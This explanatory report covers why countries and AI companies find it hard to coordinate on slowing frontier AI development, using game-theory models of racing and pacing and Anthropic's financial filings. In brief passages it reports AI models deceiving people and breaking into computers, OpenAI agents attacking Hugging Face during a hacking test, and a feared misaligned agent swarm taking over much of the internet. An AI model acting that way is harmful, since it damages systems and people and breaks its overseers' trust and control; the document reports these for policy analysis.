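# Why coordinating AI development across countries is hard, and how US companies affect the global pace

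## What would it mean to coordinate AI development across countries?

Coordinating AI development across countries means that governments, and the companies they regulate, accept common arrangements for building and using advanced AI instead of each deciding alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other American firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers did not want a slowdown yet, only the means to carry one out later. These firms compete for customers and researchers, so a company that slows alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, and the signers said that countries are in the same position.

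### The actors and the vocabulary

The *frontier* is the most capable AI at a given time, including systems that a company uses only internally. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near that level. The main US ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are competing to join them. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are close behind.

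The US and Chinese governments can constrain these companies directly, and both already do. In the early summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export rules to take two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and it made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. Chinese developers must pass a state review of safety and content before they release a model, but Hajdari (2026) notes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the rules do not cover changes made afterwards. Other states control things that both countries need. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and the European Union is a large market with its own binding AI law.

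*Racing* means advancing capabilities as fast as possible for fear of falling behind a rival. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a developer might spend four extra months testing each model before training the next. A *pause* is a temporary halt to improving frontier capabilities. During a pause, a company could keep selling its existing models but would not train stronger ones.

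Arguments about who can safely slow down use two measures of distance that are easy to confuse. The *lead* is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese developer matches in October what an American one had in April, the lead is six months. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It could be three months if the follower can copy the leader's work, or a year if the follower is short of chips. People tend to quote the lead, even when catch-up time is the relevant measure.

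Copying matters so much because of *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge and capability from leading developers to others through routes such as published papers, engineers changing jobs and theft. Another route is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can put millions of questions to a rival's chatbot, train its own model on the answers, and gain part of the rival's ability without paying for the rival's research. Capability also spreads through *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall these parameters once it has released them. Hajdari compares an open-weight model to a published recipe and a closed model to a dish served only at the restaurant.

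*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments try to control chips first because, unlike ideas, chips can be counted and stopped at a border. *Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. The US Commerce Department had also just tightened its rules on foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

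*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Companies have described the beginnings of this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Anthropic's June 2026 disclosure that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term more loosely to mean AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and says a drastic acceleration began in about summer 2026.

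The remaining terms concern trust. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor with access inside an AI company similar to an employee's. Amodei cites the example of bank supervisors, who sometimes work among a bank's own staff. Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. Later that year, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example with satellite photographs of missile silos or, for AI, a count of the chips in a data centre. *Breakout* is a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back. A government that signed a pause but kept training a stronger model in an undeclared data centre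 would be attempting breakout.

### Five degrees of coordination

People use "coordination" for arrangements that vary enormously in how much countries must give up. The least demanding is a promise to tell the other side when something goes wrong. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Even this requires each side to give up some secrecy, because a government that reports a model's escape from its test environment also reveals what the model can do and where the security around it failed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes that the two countries also exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and news of their internal capabilities. Military planners would resist that much more,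 since the other side could use the locations to target the data centres.

With common testing standards, developers in different countries would run the same tests on their models, and governments would accept each other's results. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) points out that both countries have already done significant work on assessment, the United States through its standards institute and China through chatbot licensing and a compulsory register of algorithms. Developers would lose the freedom to choose their own tests and pass marks, and sometimes their release dates. Common standards are hard to establish even within one country. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls in September 2026. They accepted outside auditors,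 but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

Countries can agree to limit particular uses of AI without limiting what anyone builds. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Such limits are easy to agree on when neither side wants the use in question. Werbach expects little agreement on other uses, such as AI that finds unknown software flaws to attack or persuades people to spy. These uses are frightening in hostile hands but valuable to a country's own intelligence service, so he doubts that either country will give them up.

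An agreement to slow AI development would limit progress itself. In Amodei's version, training continues, but developers take the time to align each model (to make its goals and behaviour match what they intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would give up the revenue from models they could have sold sooner. Governments would give up part of their lead unless the rival slowed as well, and it is not obvious what would count as equal slowing. If two developers both halve their speed, the distance between them stays the same but the follower takes twice as long to cover it, which benefits the leader and gives the follower reason to be suspicious.

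Of the forms coordination could take, a halt would require countries to give up the most. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Other proposals set dates for a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, examines a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During a halt, the parties would forgo all the benefits that stronger systems could bring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives this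 as the reason most proposals provide for an end to the agreement. The parties would also give up considerable sovereignty, because rivals would not trust each other to keep such a large commitment without inspecting each other's data centres.

The order from easy to hard is only rough, since the difficulty of an agreement depends a lot on how compliance is checked. The military pledge was easy to make partly because Trump and Xi announced no means of inspecting it. A testing standard that gave foreign inspectors access to a company's unreleased models could be harder to agree on than a vague promise to go slower.

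### Companies against companies, countries against countries

The US government could impose the same rules on all American AI developers. If Congress ordered each of them to test for four months before training its next model, none would lose ground to another American firm. No authority can bind the United States and China in that way, so they would have to hold each other to any agreement. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the idea to AI.

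Each contest makes the other harder to settle. Officials who might restrain American companies see them as national champions. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The rivalry between companies also drives the one between countries. Whenever one American firm answers another with a stronger model, Chinese developers have a higher standard to match and new outputs to learn from, and Beijing has more reason to fear falling behind. A treaty also depends on domestic politics, because a government can credibly promise only the restraint it can impose on its own companies.

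Amodei's plan starts domestically for roughly this reason. Companies admit evaluators, then developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits with their governments' support, and the United States seeks an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei thinks the controls make slowing down safe, but in China, pairing them with an agreement can look like a way to freeze the American lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

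Countries that distrust each other this much can still share some information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivals all have an incentive to share solutions to the alignment problem. It cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the US shared information about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons because it benefited from its rival's weapons being safer. Sharing is harder with AI because a method for making models more obedient may also make them more useful, so a government could not always share safety methods without giving up some of its advantage.

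### The case for slowing down, and the case against

People who favour slowing down AI development have become more specific about how they would use the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models act on their own, and some have deceived people and broken into computers, so researchers can study real failures. He believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

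His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess about a competitor's failure, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Others find such language far too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge with comparable odds of collapse would be closed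 at once.

Opponents of a slowdown first point to what the world would lose. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a two-year delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved. It would also have a financial cost, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

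Many people also doubt the danger. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and in November he called the technology "almost completely good". Some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. That suspicion is reasonable, but his motives don't change what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

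A deeper objection is that coordination could itself concentrate power, since anyone able to slow every developer down must be able to stop any of them. The regime in *The Closing Window* would combine limits on training compute with the consolidation of AI hardware, restrictions on research and international verification. Some proposals would go as far as an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. Critics call this approach international tyranny. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argued that a world with one dominant model and a single point of failure would be extremely fragile, though Nvidia also had a commercial interest in selling chips to many developers. Advocates of restraint can reply that a race concentrates power too. Trump has said that whoever wins the race will probably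 win outright, which GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) treats as a reason for alarm.

Much of the disagreement is over whether countries should slow down at all or only whether one should do so alone. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this is an argument against an American pause that China ignores, and would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. People who would still refuse, because of the cures AI could bring or the danger of tyranny, disagree with pause advocates about what is desirable, while people who would accept share the advocates' aim and doubt only that the other parties would keep their word.

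## Why do rivals keep racing when all of them might prefer to slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange because it raises the economic puzzle of why two firms that both prefer to slow down would keep going. The answer depends on what a firm gains by racing while its rival holds back, and on how much danger each additional racer adds.

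### One example, three games

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. A disaster leaves both with 0 points. Otherwise, a country that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 2, and if both make the same choice, each gets 6. The chance of disaster is q if only one country races, p if both do and, for simplicity, zero if neither does.

A country's expected payoff is the points it would get without a disaster, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. With q = 0.2, for example, a lone racer expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points and its rival expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The table gives one country's expected points under three assumptions about risk.

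| What happens | q = 0.2, p = 0.4 | q = 0.5, p = 0.7 | q = 0.5, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival paces | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| It paces, the rival races | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pacing is always best |

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.4, racing is better whatever the rival does. It brings 8 points instead of 6 if the rival paces, and 3.6 instead of 1.6 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 3.6 each, although each would get 6 if both paced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help, because a country would race even if it were certain its rival would pace. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever breaks it.

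With q = 0.5 and p = 0.7, a lone racer expects only 5 points, so a country that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, for an expected 1.8 points rather than 1. This is a *stag hunt*, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both countries pacing and both countries racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own choice. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, a country should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pace.

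With p = 0.9, a country does better by pacing even if its rival races (1 point versus 0.6), because the danger added by joining the race outweighs the extra points. Neither country therefore needs to trust the other in order to pace.

Two thresholds separate these games. Racing is no longer the better choice against a pacing rival once q exceeds 0.4, or against a racing rival once p exceeds (2 + q)/3, which is about 0.83 when q is 0.5. A low q with a very high p, such as 0.2 and 0.8, produces a game of chicken, in which each country wants to be the only racer.

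### Which game are the rivals in?

Supporters of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view as a payoff table with that structure, then rejects the view, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, because the dangers make each side prefer to cooperate as long as the other does.

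Let W be the gain from winning the race and D the harm from catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. In the worked example, a lone racer gains 4 points over joint pacing and loses 6 in a disaster, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4.

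How bad it would be to lose the race affects how much trust a country needs, even though it does not appear in this formula. If the lone pacer in the stag hunt got nothing, a country would need to be 64% confident that its rival would pace too, instead of 44%, before pacing made sense.

The ratio of W to D also depends on values. One commenter on the post pointed out that fast superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, so that leader might value winning as much as they fear catastrophe. The crossover would then be 50%. The post's author replied that government decision-makers, at least, are not thinking about life extension.

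*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the fear of coming second can make players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The worked example can produce the same result. Suppose disaster is equally likely with one racer or two. A country whose rival is racing then cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision and only the prize matters. But if the rival paces and the disaster would be terrible enough, pacing is still the best reply. At least in this example, then, a country facing such a disaster has reason to race only if it already expects its rival to race.

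Some people face no dilemma, because they would rather everyone raced. The worked example leaves them out because it gives rivals 6 points whenever they are level, whatever their speed, which ignores the benefits of getting better AI sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that includes those benefits. In each round, two players get 2 points each if both play unsafe and 1 each if both play safe, a structure called Deadlock. Both do better by playing safe only when the risk that builds up over the race can exceed about 13%. Trump, who doubts the danger, may well see the contest this way.

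Two models from RAND, an American research organisation, emphasise perceived risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. If both think the benefit of being first outweighs the risks of haste, they tend to accelerate. If they think the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so it cannot represent a lasting pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

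### Cutting safety to finish first

Developers decide how much testing to skip, not simply whether to race or slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision, and much later work starts from its model.

Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

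The solution is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity, e. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

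Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, so that capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but they don't often win. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning.

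This model leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck with a measure called *decisiveness*, m, which is how reliably a small advantage wins the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, and about 88% when m is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

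Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart relax, while those that find they are nearly even cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds 6. Nobody has measured m for AI. Recursive self-improvement would presumably raise it, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

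The historical cases fit the model rather neatly. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Sputnik launch, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But these cases were already known when the theory was developed, and they show more about how hard states competed than about how much safety they gave up.

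How a large gap between rivals affects risk depends on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related finding from the same group, that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A large American lead could therefore reassure China if it is only mildly competitive, but make it reckless if it is frightened.

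### When would rivals pace without a treaty?

The players in these safety-cutting models choose once and then wait to see who wins, but AI developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms that can do this would pace their development without any government making them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

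At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms share a *hazard*, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. As the frontier moves further above the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises. Even if both firms pause, a frontier above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

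The firms are tempted to cross the threshold because each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α. Its profit also shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always moves at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, two firms tied at the safety threshold advance at speed g, the rate at which safety improves. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader may race a little further, then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. If the frontier is already too far past the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting, so they race even under this strategy.

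The strategies that survive depend on the *effective hazard*, h, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. The table shows the results for α = 2 and β = 1.

| Which strategies are equilibria | Condition | If g = 0.5 | If g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing only | h below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| Both racing and pacing | h between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
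| Pacing only | h above (1 − g)α | above 1 | above 0.2 |

Each cutoff is the hazard level that equals the profit growth racing adds. When two firms both race instead of both pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both firms do better by racing, and either can secure at least the racing payoff by breaking away. If a firm's rival always races, slowing down from 1 to g reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, since the rival's capability rises either way. Once the hazard exceeds that reduction, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

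The middle row describes a stag hunt played over time, in which both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival races throughout earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Safety research changes firms' incentives to race as well as the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the only equilibrium from racing to pacing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

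The table contains no prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that each firm sees the other's progress instantly, so a firm that starts racing meets an immediate response. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that capabilities stay hidden inside a company for a time L before it deploys them. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can notice, and keeps that lead when the rival responds. In the middle region, if the hazard stays below the upper cutoff however far the frontier advances, pacing survives only when L is below some limit. Above that limit, both firms still prefer joint pacing to a race, but each gains by secretly racing.

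The formula's limit on the lag is sensitive to the hazard rate. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can withstand a lag of about 0.6 time units. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 cuts that limit to about 0.09. If a time unit were a year, the tolerable period of secrecy would drop from about seven months to one. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the lag, which is a more practical argument for such access than goodwill, though monitoring a foreign rival would be harder.

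*Racing to Ruin*, a July paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns instantly when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from continuing. If the news travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better monitoring rules out racing forever, but it tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and slightly faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which they stop at once, because it makes waiting for the other side more attractive.

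Information is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* and mostly useful here because the models describe different kinds of information. A country that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to speed up, while one that can see its rival slowing down has a reason to slow down too. In principle, inspections that showed whether each side was keeping to an agreed pace, but revealed as little as possible about who was ahead, would provide the benefit with less of the harm.

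One weakness of the September model is that its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety research needs strong models to study, as Amodei argues, pacing would slow the threshold too, and the case for pacing would be weaker than the cutoffs suggest. The model also errs in the other direction, because its firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

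### Can a moratorium serve a country's own interest?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often concede that the world would be better off with one, but object that each country would still gain by defecting. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that countries would gain by defecting only under some conditions. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the argument from its formulas.

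Two states each choose to pause, which removes the risk, or to race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs both sides C. Racing improves a state's odds of winning by a factor that is larger when the technology is predictable and smaller when nobody is sure how, or whether, superintelligence can be built. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too as long as

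C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (its chance of losing if both make the same choice) − 1,

where B is 0.15 divided by the technological uncertainty, σ.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), a joint pause is stable once catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that ratio, C, only racing is stable. If C exceeded about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between the two figures the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to. If the contest is less winner-takes-all (W = 0.7) or more uncertain (σ = 0.2), a joint pause becomes stable when C is about 0.8.

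These numbers are easy to accept for anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. But a pause is harder to agree on when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It would join a pause at any value of C, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard would join only if C were above about 3.6. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. A country that wants its rival to accept a pause may therefore have to make losing less frightening, for example by promising to share the benefits, which would lower W.

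In this model, one of the two states still wins safely after the pause, so the result supports delaying the technology to make it safe more than it supports giving it up. The 15% figure comes from expert surveys, which the paper acknowledges are very uncertain. The paper also argues that governments increasingly see C as high, citing open letters, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of national safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread since 2023, but not that either Washington or Beijing puts C above the threshold. The opinion polls cited are largely American, whereas a stable pause needs both governments.

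### What if the players are less alike?

All these results become more fragile when rivals disagree about the danger, because an agreement is only as strong as the least worried party's belief in that danger. In the worked example, suppose one country believes the risks are those of the stag hunt (0.5 and 0.7) while the other believes they are those of the prisoner's dilemma (0.2 and 0.4). The sceptical country races whatever its rival does. Its rival knows this, so it races as well. If the worried country instead believed that p was 0.9, it would slow down alone, expecting 1 point while the sceptic expected 8.

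Countries can also be wrong about each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and assess, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead. According to the paper, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's intentions would make no difference to American policy in a prisoner's dilemma, but they matter a great deal in a stag hunt. There, if the United States wrongly thinks China is racing, it will race, and China will then have good reason to follow.

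Patience makes restraint easier. Suppose the countries play the prisoner's dilemma every year, a disaster ends the game for good, and each threatens to race forever if the other races once. Cheating brings 8 points this year instead of 6, followed by a dangerous race. The threat sustains pacing if each country values next year's points at more than about 35% of this year's, and most governments are more patient than that. But the threat works only if the victim notices the cheating within the year and can still respond the next year, so it does not deter a country that expects to win outright. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience also favours pacing because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards they would face later in a race. If the hazard does not grow, patience does not change the firms' cutoffs.

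Governments may care about their position relative to a rival as well as their own gains. Suppose each country subtracts a fraction k of the other's points from its own. Both the stag hunt and the game in which pacing was always best become prisoner's dilemmas once k exceeds one fifth. At k = 0.2, a country that comes second without a disaster scores 2 − (0.2 × 10) = 0, the same as in a disaster. So in these games, rivalry undoes the case for restraint only when leaders regard losing the race as no better than shared ruin. Some may feel that way about an enemy they expect to dominate them permanently. It is an extreme view, though, and people who call a rival's victory intolerable should be asked whether they really think it would be as bad as a disaster for both countries.

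More rivals usually make things worse. In the stag hunt, a country with one rival needs to be 44% sure that the rival will slow down, so being 80% sure is more than enough. But with five rivals, each independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is only 33%. If a single holdout can spoil the pause and the payoffs are otherwise similar, the country should race. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Visibility also helps. *Racing to Ruin* argues that rivals who see each other stop will all stop in time. This argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows the others will see it, and the last has nobody left to race.

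A race between two countries involves more than two players. Roussel and colleagues point out that the governing party in the US also has to compete to keep the presidency every four years, so it may choose short-term policies that go against the country's long-term interest.

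## What pushes American AI companies to go fast, and what holds them back?

In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which contains real figures for the incentives in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI is still private and Google's AI business is part of a much larger company, so Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of what a frontier developer stands to lose by slowing down.

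### What does a late model cost?

Customers switch quickly to whichever model is best. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Many customers can leave without breaking a contract. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for Claude by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

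An AI company's growth can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 145% the quarter before. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that users disliked while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the same quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But OpenAI had also cut its prices steeply, and Anthropic still took in about $17 billion, so model quality is only part of the explanation.

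Developers also book computing power years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the chips unused, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the total at up to $807 billion, including contracts that Anthropic could still cancel. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

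A delay of a few weeks would not endanger these payments. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. A developer can also use its training chips to serve customers during a delay. But a pause of several years could be ruinous, because the contracts assume revenue that probably depends on stronger models. OpenAI has less room to wait, because it is losing money and needs investors to keep believing in its growth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's revenue.

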